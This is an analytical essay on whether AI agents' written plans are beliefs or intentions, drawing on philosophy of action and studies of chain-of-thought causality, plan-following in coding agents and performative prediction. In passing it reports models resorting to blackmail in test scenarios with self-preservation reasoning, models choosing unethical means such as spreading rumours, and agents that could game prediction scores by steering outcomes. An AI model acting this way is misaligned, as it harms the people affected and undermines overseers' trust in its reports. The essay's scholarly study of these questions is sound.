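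This is better evidence than the written plan, because the plan for the rhyme was not in the text. But it is evidence only of something that directs action, and a cognitivist also needs a belief. The experiment does not show that Claude believed the line would end in "rabbit". The philosopher Iwan Williams compared two kinds of internal representation with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. According to his abstract on PhilPeople, the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

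Beckmann and Butlin also imagine that a different model takes over after the words "His hunger". It receives the text but not the first model's activations, so it might continue "grew into a lifelong habit" instead. A written plan is more likely to survive such a change. A model that took over just after "I will run the tests first" would read the sentence and probably run the tests. Only the text carries the plan across, so if the activations contain a belief, each new model has to form its own.

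### The character

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) offers another answer when he asks how a model trained on text by many people who disagree with each other could have beliefs at all. He imagines an encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of claims A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, so a model that learns to continue these articles has to infer from the opening which type of author is writing.

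Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten claims long, without labelling who wrote which. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type claims 89% of the time.

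Andreas concludes that the network as a whole believes neither A nor B. It represents what an author believes, and that representation guides what it writes. The beliefs belong only to the agents it is modelling at the time. For the coding agent, "I will run the tests first" makes a certain author more likely, presumably a programmer who plans to run the tests, and the model continues as that programmer would. Andreas adds that a model starts out committed to no particular set of beliefs and acquires a set token by token, partly by chance.

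Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe language models as "role-playing" different characters, a description that *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes and builds on. This fits the sceptical view. When a model writes a sailor's diary, the sailor who expects to leave for Lisbon is fictional. When it writes a plan to run some tests, the programmer who expects to run them may be fictional too.

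One difference is that the tests really do run. An actor who plays a cook and chops real onions on stage chops them intentionally, even though the cook is fictional. The sceptic can reply that the actor has his own reasons, such as keeping his job, and expects to chop onions because he knows the play. On the role-play view, the model has no reasons or expectations besides the character's.

Characters may also be less fleeting than the comparison with a play suggests. Developers first train models on text, then train them further to behave as a helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin report a study that compared models' activations as they played 275 roles, from librarian to demon. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation among the roles. In all three models tested, the main dimension ran from roles like the assistant to quite different ones. Other researchers found a direction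 in the activations that tracks how much the current character likes a task. It was strongly active for creative writing when the model played the usual assistant, and for writing a scam email when it played an evil character.

If what a model likes depends on the character in this way, it makes some sense to attribute its preferences, and perhaps its beliefs, to the character. But a soap opera character can also keep the same tastes and opinions for years, under successive writers, and it still has no beliefs. So even if stability overcomes the objection that characters are too short-lived to believe anything, it doesn't show that a model's character is more than a fictional one.

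### Model, tools and notes together

The model only outputs commands, and the harness runs them. So perhaps the whole system, including the text of the plan, believes it will run the tests.

Beckmann and Butlin discuss a related view of David Chalmers's, that what we talk to in a conversation is a "thread", a series of runs of one or more models in which each run continues the conversation from the one before. A thread survives a move to another server or a switch to another model, so this view would suit an agent whose plan outlasts the model that wrote it. Beckmann and Butlin object that switching models replaces all the internal states at once, so they would count two minds in succession instead of one.

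Adding tools and notes to a model that believes nothing doesn't seem to create a believer. If a cook forgets the recipe and looks at her card, she comes to believe that the onions go first, and we don't need to say that she and the card believe it jointly. But the system as a whole could still have beliefs that its parts lack, just as the cook has beliefs although no single neuron in her head does. To find out whether it has any, we would have to look at how it behaves.

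### Attributing beliefs because they predict behaviour

Interpretationists think it is a mistake to look for the part that holds the belief. In the version Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman set out, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

We usually need to know what something wants before we can tell what it believes. If a dog creeps towards an empty kitchen, we infer that it believes there is food there, because we know dogs want food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything, and that there is no firm line between acting and speaking for a model that only converses. A coding agent is easier to interpret in one respect, because an engineer can compare what it wrote with the command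 it ran.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether beliefs predict what models do. They gave models 500 cases on each of three topics: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and what the results of social science experiments were. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to do, such as whether to take a bet. They tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

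Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and their choices often changed when the same decision was worded differently, for example as a bet.

They also had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case depended on which reasoning it had just written. So what a model writes can change what it then treats as likely. This suggests that some of these beliefs, if they are beliefs, belong to a particular run and not to the model in general.

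None of the questions was about the model's own future actions, but an engineer could extend the method to plans. After the agent writes its plan, the engineer could ask in separate copies of the run how likely it is to run the tests first, whether a colleague may use the test server in the next five minutes, and whether it would bet on editing the file first. If a single probability of running the tests first explained all these answers and what the agent then did, the plan would not only prompt the next command but also inform the agent's other decisions that depend on whether the tests will run. In this respect it would resemble the cook's belief rather than the card alone.

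Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) gives one reason for caution. People are surprised when their beliefs turn out false, but linking a program's stored expectations to a surprise signal isn't enough to give it beliefs in the everyday sense, which also involve moods, strength of conviction and much else.

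### The ambulance

Ward and colleagues propose a test for intention that doesn't depend on finding a belief. Suppose a user tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack, and it tells him to call an ambulance. To find out whether it intended him to call one, the experimenter changes the message to say that an ambulance is already on its way, and asks again. By their definition, GPT-4 intended him to call an ambulance if it now tells him to take an aspirin instead, but not if it gives the same advice as before.

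In general, a model intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in advance meaningfully changes its response. The same test would apply to the coding agent, which might run the tests first to get an up-to-date list of failures. The engineer can put such a list in the context before the agent starts. If the agent then goes straight to the edit, it would otherwise have run the tests to get the list. If it runs them anyway, either it doesn't trust the list or getting one had little to do with why it runs the tests.

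In 2024 Ward and colleagues ran multiple-choice versions of this test on language models. One set tested whether a model would choose a helpful response and switch to another when the first was no longer needed. For example, it had to suggest a painkiller for a headache, but choose a different helpful response if the user had already taken one. The smallest models scored lowest, while GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models came close to a perfect score. Another set tested whether models would choose unethical means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a boss to get the boss's job. Many models scored near 0.25, the score expected from random choice, and GPT-3.5 was the most likely to show an intention to use such means.

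These models are now old, and the sceptic's main objection doesn't depend on how well they did. A printed first-aid chart that reads "Call an ambulance. If one is already coming, take an aspirin" would pass the test in this case without intending anything. Models do better than a chart because they adapt in situations nobody wrote instructions for, but the sceptic can attribute this to patterns in their training text.

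Cognitivists object instead that an agent could pass the test without expecting anything. GPT-4 could adapt its advice perfectly while having no view about whether the user would follow it. Ward and colleagues measure something closer to having a purpose. Passing their test would be some evidence of the desire that Velleman requires behind the expectation, but not of the expectation itself.

### What each side would accept

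Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Requiring both seems reasonable, because the rhyming experiment finds an internal representation but no clear belief, and the ambulance test shows a disposition to act without examining the model's internals. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method in which researchers list what beliefs, desires and intentions each typically do, then check which list an internal state fits. It argues that this method has problems even in standard cases unless researchers also study behaviour.

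An engineer could combine the two by looking for an activation pattern that represents the tests running first, then suppressing it while leaving the written plan in place. If the agent stopped running the tests first and also began telling colleagues that the test server was free, the pattern would have been functioning much like a belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye should take such a result seriously, because they count a thought that explains a speaker's words as an implicit intention. They could still dispute that the pattern was about tests.

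Other sceptics might say that a belief requires a conscious believer. Ward and colleagues mention the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's term "belief*", which covers what a believer is disposed to do and think but leaves out conscious experience. A cognitivist could probably use belief* in place of belief, since none of Velleman's three conditions mentions experience. But on Velleman's account the model would also need a desire, or at least a counterpart of desire that leaves out conscious experience.

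## Whether a belief that makes itself true counts as knowledge

Suppose the sceptic is wrong and the coding agent does believe that it will run the tests first, and suppose this belief helps cause it to do so. The agent then has a true belief, but that may not be enough for knowledge. Someone who trusts her horoscope and happens to be right about who will win a race still doesn't know who will win. Anyone who thinks that an intention can amount to knowledge of what one will do has to explain what the agent has that the horoscope reader lacks.

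### Believing ahead of the evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Harman and Velleman answer that a person may form a belief if she knows that, once she has formed it, it will be true and she will have sufficient evidence for it. In an example from *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Tamsin is choosing between going to bed and staying up to read. She does not yet have good evidence that she will go to bed, but if she decides to go, her evidence will be her decision and what she knows about how such decisions turn out.

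Antill (2016) explains in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* that Velleman defends the condition by appealing to the purpose of rules of evidence. A rule against believing things without evidence protects people from false beliefs. If Tamsin's belief is sure to be true once she forms it, the rule doesn't protect her from anything. Velleman says that she is "running toward the evidence" and not ahead of it, because her belief will supply the missing evidence.

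The coding agent could meet this condition if its context contained a record showing that it nearly always begins with whichever step its plan puts first. From this record, the agent could tell that either belief would very probably be true once formed. It could not tell this without the record, even if its plans worked just as well.

Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how her beliefs come true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Newstead and, in later work, Velleman apply this to intention. If a person's intention to do something reliably leads her to do it, the belief it involves may be knowledge. A child can then know that she is going to the swings without having considered how often she does what she decides to do. Likewise, the coding agent would only need to be reliable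 to know what it will do, whether or not it had seen its record.

This makes knowledge fairly easy to get. The insomniac is convinced that he will stay awake, and his conviction reliably keeps him awake, so by this standard he knows that he will. That seems right, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. So even if the agent's belief is knowledge by this standard, it may not be practical knowledge, which a person has through intending. Setiya's horse race is harder for the reliabilist. A man believes that Bucephalus will win, but only because he has bet on him. With the benevolent spirit's help, he will be right every time, so the reliabilist has to say that he knows who will win.

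### Whether beliefs must follow the facts

Long argues in his 1992 review of *Practical Reflection* that Velleman's expectations fail every test of knowledge, because the facts do not cause them, nothing justifies forming them, and they are not even true.

When Tamsin sees rain at the window, the rain causes her belief that it is raining. When she expects to go to bed, her expectation helps cause her to go. No future event causes anyone's present belief about it, but a weather forecaster can still know that it will rain tomorrow. Her belief and the rain share a cause, the low pressure she has measured. If a shared cause is a good enough connection for knowledge, it is hard to see why a belief that helps cause the event should be less well connected to it.

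Long also argues that only a reality that doesn't depend on a belief can make it true. Tamsin's going to bed depends on her expecting to, so on his view it can't make her expectation true. Velleman might say that earlier causes, such as her tiredness, make it true. Long replies that Velleman would then have to give up epistemic freedom. If her tiredness makes "I'll go to bed" true, she could have correctly predicted that she would stay up only if her earlier state had been different, and Velleman doesn't want her freedom to depend on that.

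Antill answers objections of this kind by distinguishing two ways a belief might depend on the facts. Whether a belief is correct must depend on whether things are as it represents them, but the belief can still have helped make them that way. Someone who believes that she is thinking makes this true by believing it, and nobody concludes that her belief isn't true. This seems to answer Long's point about truth.

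His point about justification is harder to answer. Long allows, for the sake of argument, that the expectation is justified as soon as it exists. But forming it still comes logically before the justification, even if both happen in the same instant, so Tamsin forms it without justification. One reply uses a distinction that Antill credits to Barbara Winters, between what generates a belief and what sustains it. If a detective suspects the butler out of snobbery and then sees a recording of him taking the silver, she knows that he took it, even though snobbery generated her belief. Similarly, Tamsin may know that she is going to bed once she has decided, because her decision and her past reliability now support her belief. The reply doesn't help a strong cognitivist with the decision itself, because if deciding is forming a belief, and Tamsin forms that belief without justification, then deciding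 looks irrational.

### The chasm and the toy bear

Rae Langton raises this worry in "Intention as Faith" (2004). In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person stands before a great chasm with no evidence that she can leap it, but she knows that if she believes she can, she will. Harman and Velleman's condition allows her to form the belief. But it looks more like an act of faith than a rational belief, and it isn't clear that she could form it at all.

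The chasm example may be persuasive partly because readers doubt that anyone could know such a thing about a jump. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Alison Fernandes adapts a gentler case from Langton. A boy named Carlo has noticed that he gets whatever present he believes Santa will bring, within reason. In fact his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Fernandes thinks that Carlo still isn't justified in forming the belief that he will get a toy bear, or any other toy, and that learning about his mother's part wouldn't change this. Justification depends on the evidence a person has, not on the evidence she would have if she believed something else.

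This seems right about the Carlo who believes in Santa, since he is trying to find out what Santa has planned. It is less clearly right about the Carlo who knows how his mother chooses, because he can get a bear by expecting one. For him, "I'm getting a bear" is rather like the customer's "I'll have the salad". If he expects a bear because he would like one, he seems to be choosing his present, though oddly he chooses it by believing he will get it.

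Fernandes thinks epistemic freedom relies on this odd ability to believe at will. In one of her examples, Raamy knows that if he believed he would swim into a certain river, he would do it out of stubbornness. But the river is full of crocodiles, and he is too frightened to form the belief. He would be right if he believed it, but he isn't free to believe it, and swimming doesn't seem like an option to him.

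She also points out that a belief can make itself true even when it rests on ordinary evidence. Suppose Tamsin is undecided between going to bed and reading her book. Her partner tells her that she will go to bed, and because she believes him, she does. Her belief helps make itself true, as a decision would, but she formed it by taking his word. Velleman can deny that this belief is a decision, because it didn't come from a desire. Fernandes replies that coming from a desire does nothing to justify a belief. If she is right, Velleman needs the desire to explain why a belief is an intention, but can't use it to explain why the belief is knowledge.

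James Joyce uses self-fulfilling beliefs in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given her probabilities and preferences. Isaac Levi had argued that an agent can't deliberate about an act while predicting whether she will do it. Joyce replies that she can, because her prediction doesn't constrain her. On his account, Tamsin's decision to go to bed is her belief that she decides to go to bed. Whatever evidence she had beforehand, the belief makes itself true, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

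Fernandes objects that Tamsin still lacks justification when she forms this belief. Even if Joyce can answer her, his account shows only that Tamsin knows what she has decided. She may know that she has decided to go to bed but still fall asleep in her chair. To know that she will get to bed, she also needs to know that her decision will be effective, and for that she relies on ordinary evidence. Similarly, a coding agent that wrote "I have decided to run the tests first" might make it true that it had decided this, but still not run them first.

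### Acquiring a true belief and believing what is true

Antill develops a further objection to Velleman in *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018). In the example, an eccentric millionaire offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Whether you believe that you will be a millionaire or that you won't, you can be sure that your belief will be true, but you can't infer from this whether you will be a millionaire.

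Antill concludes that acquiring a true belief and believing what is true are different aims, though a person usually can't achieve one without the other. Moore's puzzle about rain is one exception. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" may be true of someone in a windowless office, yet she couldn't acquire a true belief by believing it. Velleman's condition guarantees that Tamsin will acquire a true belief whichever way she decides. But according to Antill, belief aims at what is true, so Tamsin needs something that shows she will go to bed rather than stay up.

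The same reason can be good enough for either of two actions. If lemonade and iced tea would quench your thirst equally well, your thirst is a good enough reason to drink either. This doesn't hold for the belief that you will become a millionaire and the belief that you won't. Anything that showed one to be true would show the other to be false, and the millionaire's offer doesn't show either to be true.

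Grice raised a problem about a trip to London that depends on his accepting that he will go. He would have good evidence that he will go only if he already accepted it. By similar reasoning, you might conclude that you should believe you won't be a millionaire, since you don't yet believe that you will. Antill thinks this reasoning wrongly treats your beliefs as settled before you deliberate. People normally find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, but here whether you will be a millionaire depends on what you come to believe while deliberating. He concludes that the evidence doesn't support belief, disbelief or suspending judgement.

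Some philosophers reject Antill's account of what belief aims at and hold that a belief is acceptable if forming it results in a true belief. They can keep Velleman's condition, but they have to accept that it can be acceptable to believe either of two contradictory things on the same evidence, which few philosophers who discuss evidence would allow.

Antill argues in the dissertation that you should believe that you will be a millionaire. Your reason should be that being a millionaire would be good, not that the belief would be useful, as it would be if someone paid you to believe that pigs can fly. He calls this an optimistic reason. It is normally a bad reason to believe something, but he thinks that when what happens depends on what you believe, you can determine what is true by deciding what is to be true.

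This brings Antill close to Hieronymi, who separates the question of whether someone will do a thing from the question of whether to do it. It also helps with Carlo, who can expect a bear because a bear would be good, without guessing at anyone's plans. The insomniac is a useful test of Antill's rule, which implies that he ought to expect to sleep if expecting it would put him to sleep. He may see this and lie awake anyway. He knows that he will stay awake but hasn't decided to, because his conviction comes from worry and doesn't respond to how good sleep would be.

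### A forecast with three right answers

A small model shows why evidence can't make this choice. Suppose the coding agent writes down a probability q that it will run the tests first, and that having this number in its context affects what it does. Let f(q) be the real probability that results. The function below is invented, not measured from any agent:

f(q) = 0.05 + 0.9(3q² − 2q³)

If the agent writes 0, it still runs the tests first 5% of the time, and if it writes 1, it does so 95% of the time. A forecast q is accurate when f(q) = q, which makes it a fixed point of f. If we write q as 0.5 + x, the function becomes 0.5 + 1.35x − 1.8x³, which equals 0.5 + x when x is 0 or about ±0.44. So the three accurate forecasts are roughly 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94.

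| Probability the agent writes | Real probability | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.056 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.188 |
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.049 |

The penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and what happens, counting 1 if the tests run first and 0 if they don't.

The forecast of 0.5 is accurate but unstable. If the agent writes 0.6, the real probability is 0.63. If it corrects its forecast to 0.63, the real probability rises to about 0.68, and further corrections raise it to 0.94. The same process takes an agent that starts at 0.4 down to 0.06.

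Suppose the agent knows this function exactly. It knows that 0.94 would be accurate if it wrote 0.94, and that the same is true of 0.06. Nothing more it could learn about the function would favour either forecast. An engineer who knew that the agent usually starts at 0.6 could predict that it would end at 0.94. But the usual starting point is evidence about which forecast the agent will make, and the agent still has to choose one. A person would choose by considering whether running the tests first was a good idea, while a language model might choose partly by a random draw.

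In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study forecasts of this kind. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a predictive model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on those data doesn't change it. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and predictions affect the world weakly enough. With squared error, the second condition here is that any change in the forecast moves the real probability by a smaller amount. In the invented function, raising the forecast from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the real probability by about 0.0135, so the guarantee of a single stable forecast doesn't apply. All three accurate forecasts are stable by their definition,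 because retraining on the data that each one produces would leave it unchanged. The forecast of 0.5 is unstable only in the sense that any small error in it grows with each correction.

An accurate forecast can also be uninformative. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however they affect events, but that these predictions can be as uninformative as possible. The first part of this result answers economists' old worry that public forecasts might always defeat themselves. The forecast of 0.5 illustrates the second part. It is exactly right, yet it has the highest average penalty of any forecast the agent could make, and a user who reads it learns nothing about which step will come first.

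Forecasters are often scored with proper scoring rules, such as the squared penalty, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports her real beliefs. This holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when it does, the forecast with the best score is generally not accurate, so rewarding an agent for its score doesn't ensure that its forecasts are accurate.

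The last row of the table illustrates their result. By writing 0.99, the agent overstates the real probability by about four percentage points, but its average penalty falls from 0.056 to 0.049 because the exaggeration makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. Writing 0.01 would do equally well, so the score gives the agent no reason to run the tests first rather than last. A less symmetrical function could make the score favour one order, but only because the agent could make that order more certain, whether or not it was worth choosing.

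Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules for yes-or-no questions so that the highest-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence on the outcome has a limit. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Other arrangements, including repeated retraining and prediction markets, lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts.

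They also note that developers train language models with a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic rule. In ordinary training this gives a model no reason to exaggerate, because the documents it predicts already exist. But a developer might score an agent's stated probabilities against what the agent then did. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways of predicting well: learning how things will go and steering them. An agent trained on such scores could improve them by steering, announcing with near certainty what it would do and then almost always doing it.

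Such an agent would act as it predicted because doing so had made its predictions come true. This is much closer to Velleman's aim of knowing what one is doing than a tendency to continue text coherently is. But the agent would satisfy that aim equally well if it always announced that it would edit the file first and then did so, which means it would still need another reason to run the tests.

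## Whether plans cause what agents do, and how often agents carry them out

The examples so far have used invented numbers for the coding agent's behavior, and in most of them its plan strongly affected what it did next. Real agents may differ. An agent that writes "I will run the tests first" and then does so may have acted because of the plan, or it might have run the tests first anyway.

The same is true of people. Suppose a woman writes "coffee" and "dentist at three" on her list for the day, and does both. She may well have gone to the dentist because of the list, since she tends to forget appointments. But the list didn't cause her to make coffee, because the habit that led her to write the word would have led her to make it anyway.

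### A plan that steers and a plan that is idle

A plan may match an action because it causes the action, as with the dentist. Or an earlier tendency may produce both the plan and the action, as with the coffee. Both explanations can also be true. An agent inclined to run the tests first is likely to write that plan, and writing it may strengthen the inclination.

How often plans and actions match doesn't show which of these is the case. An engineer has to put different plans into the same context and compare what the agent does. If c is the context before the plan and a is running the tests first, she compares

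P(a | c, do(tests-first plan)) with P(a | c, do(edit-first plan))

Here "do" marks something that an experimenter sets rather than observes. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the same notation to define sufficiency and necessity for a model's written reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient to the extent that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and a step is necessary if the right answer requires it. One can likewise ask whether a plan is sufficient or necessary for an agent to run the tests first.

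The table gives invented results for two agents. Each figure is the chance that the tests run first.

| Plan in the context | Agent that its plan steers | Agent whose plan is idle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| "Tests first" | 95% | 71% |
| "Edit first" | 20% | 69% |

In the middle column, the agent usually carries out whichever plan it has, editing first in 80% of the runs with the edit-first plan. It also tends to run the tests when it has no plan, so both the plan and an earlier tendency affect what it does. In the right-hand column, the plan makes almost no difference. But if that agent nearly always writes the tests-first plan, its logged actions will match its plans about 70% of the time. If it tended to run the tests 97% of the time instead of 70%, its plans would look almost perfectly reliable even though they had almost no effect on what it did.

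This test is easier to run on a language model than on a person. A random draw helps to decide which plan the agent writes, so an engineer who starts the agent many times from the same prompt may get both plans without writing either herself. The draw itself does not favour either action. She must still keep the text before the plan the same across runs, because a remark such as "the test suite looks broken" in some of them may lead both to the edit-first plan and to the edit.

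Deleting the plan is a weaker test than replacing it, because the agent may write it again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by having the model rewrite everything from a given sentence onwards many times. They count how many attempts it takes to remove the sentence's content, and measure its effect only in runs where the content does not reappear. In test scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, although a reader would naturally take them for its motive.

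A step can also seem to have no effect because earlier steps already lead to the same answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses this by making small changes to the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too. The paper calls a step "decorative" if it has little effect on the answer.

### Changing what the model has written

Most experiments of this kind change a model's reasoning (the text it writes before an answer or action) rather than its plans specifically. But reasoning before an action usually includes some statement of what to do.

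Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it, replaced it with filler or reworded it, and checked whether the model's answer changed. They used the rewording to test whether models hide information in their exact choice of words. Any such information contributed little to the accuracy of the answers, so the reasoning seems to have helped mainly through its meaning.

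In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied agents that had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching any locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each history, and then swapped the reasoning. Neither of the two models tested ever moved the locked file when it used the reasoning it had written for that history. When given the reasoning it had written for the other history, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When they kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the agent's decision whether to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

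The agents therefore acted on the reasoning even when the record of events in the same context contradicted it. They also seem to have relied more on the action stated in the reasoning than on the facts stated there. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about whether the file was locked, the move changed in just one pair. An accurate table of the locks helped less than reasoning did. Without reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one. The table lowered this to 32%, and the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%.

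The result did not always hold in another set of pairs, where a background program had switched the lock after the history last stated its value and the model had to work out the current state. Swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 when it used its own reasoning.

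In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b the task of fetching a key and opening a door on a small grid. They combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model then gave the move that fitted the inserted reasoning a probability of 60 to 67%, compared with only 13 to 17% for the move it had originally made on that grid.

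They also added one sentence stating that the model's second most likely move was correct. When the original move had a probability below 70%, this sentence always switched the model's choice. When that probability was 95% or more, it switched the choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10% of cases.

These are large effects. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that inserted text had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, perhaps partly because a model may treat a sentence differently if it would not have written it. The tasks also differed, since moving one cell on a grid is a simpler decision than whether to blackmail someone, and a single sentence can settle the grid move.

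In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find which sentences in a model's reasoning matter most. In one test, they generated 100 continuations to measure the influence of sentences in ten correct and ten incorrect solutions. They concluded that the reasoning is organised around high-level sentences that structure the work, rather than around individual calculations. "I will run the tests first, then edit the configuration file" is an example of a structuring sentence.

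### Choices that come before the plan

In the 2025 rhyming experiment by Anthropic, which develops Claude, the model chose "rabbit" before writing any text that announced the choice. Likewise, a model that writes "I will run the tests first" may be reporting a choice already present in its internal numbers.

Okcu and colleagues looked for this by interrupting the reasoning at many points and forcing the model to move at once. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. In the typical decision, the most probable move stopped changing about halfway through. For 753 decisions, they could find where the model explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning. In all but one of these, the most probable move had stopped changing before that point, typically more than 500 tokens earlier.

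A preference that settles before the announcement may still come from the text, because the model works out its move from the text so far when the experimenters interrupt it. If it has written that the key is two cells up and that there are walls on both sides, the text may already favour moving up before it contains the words "I will go up". The borrowed reasoning and the added sentence confirm that changing the text changes the move. So the early preference does not establish that the announcement is like the word "coffee" on the woman's list, with one earlier preference producing both the announcement and the move.

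Changing the model's internal numbers directly had less effect. When Okcu and colleagues shifted them towards a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random shift of the same size. Replacing all the numbers at one layer for up to the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in at most 20.8% of cases. The researchers note that other edits might have succeeded.

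Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a sharper transition in several families of reasoning models than in the grid world, where preferences settled gradually. The models' answer often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps didn't change its probability. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

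A plan that appears after such a point may have no effect simply because it repeats what the earlier text has settled. A different plan might still have an effect, as the added sentence did even when the model was at least 95% sure of its move. The test therefore compares different plans. Because the announcement may only repeat what was already settled, it is doubtful that the announcement is the agent's intention. A person who says "I'll take the early train" has usually decided before she speaks. If the agent has an intention, it may likewise depend on earlier reasoning that never mentions a plan.

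### Plans that developers write

Many coding agents get a plan from their developers in the prompt. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, which fixes reported bugs in real software. Its standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. They ran four models with this plan, with six variations of it, and with no plan. An agent's own tendencies can't have produced a plan that someone else wrote, so consistent differences between these conditions are effects of the plan.

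They scored each run on how many of the planned steps it included, whether those steps came in the right order, and whether it added steps outside the plan. The main results on 497 bugs were as follows.

| Plan | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Standard | Devstral-small followed the steps in order but added others; GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs; DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 often left steps out or changed their order |
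| None | All four fixed fewer bugs, with a small drop for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and a large one for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction step | All four fixed fewer bugs |
| No validation step | GPT-5 mini did much worse, DeepSeek-V3 only slightly worse |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Small drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, larger ones for the DeepSeek models |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except that DeepSeek-R1 did much worse |
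| Patch before reproducing | DeepSeek-V3 often patched first; Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first |
| Standard, repeated every five steps | All four fixed more bugs |

Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still took many of the standard steps in the usual order, presumably because of their training. So when they have a plan, much of what looks like following it is what they would do anyway. The DeepSeek models, when they had no plan, mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely of the four, yet its results worsened most without it. How closely an agent seems to follow a plan therefore may not show how much the plan affects it.

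Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often with a plan that left out the reproduction step than with no plan at all. This is good evidence that habit isn't the whole explanation, because the models already tended to reproduce bugs and the plan weakened that tendency.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. This seems right for the two models that lost a useful habit. DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence, because it wrote commands in a format the program couldn't read in 349 tasks with the reproduction step removed and in 413 with the summary added. Those failures don't show much about how it uses plans.

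Even the standard plan sometimes did harm. After repeating the experiment to allow for chance, Liu and colleagues found, for each model, 4 to 16 bugs that it fixed only without the plan. In the cases they inspected, the plan included a step to reproduce the bug, but the model wrote a faulty test and then focused on making its patch pass that test.

A plan seems to be able to lose influence while it remains in the context. Reminders of the plan helped all four models fix more bugs, even though the original was still there word for word, followed by a growing history. With reminders, DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, while the other three followed it about as closely as before. Agents also followed their plans less closely on a harder set of problems, by 13% on average, though only 31 problems were usable for that comparison.

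### Plans that agents write themselves

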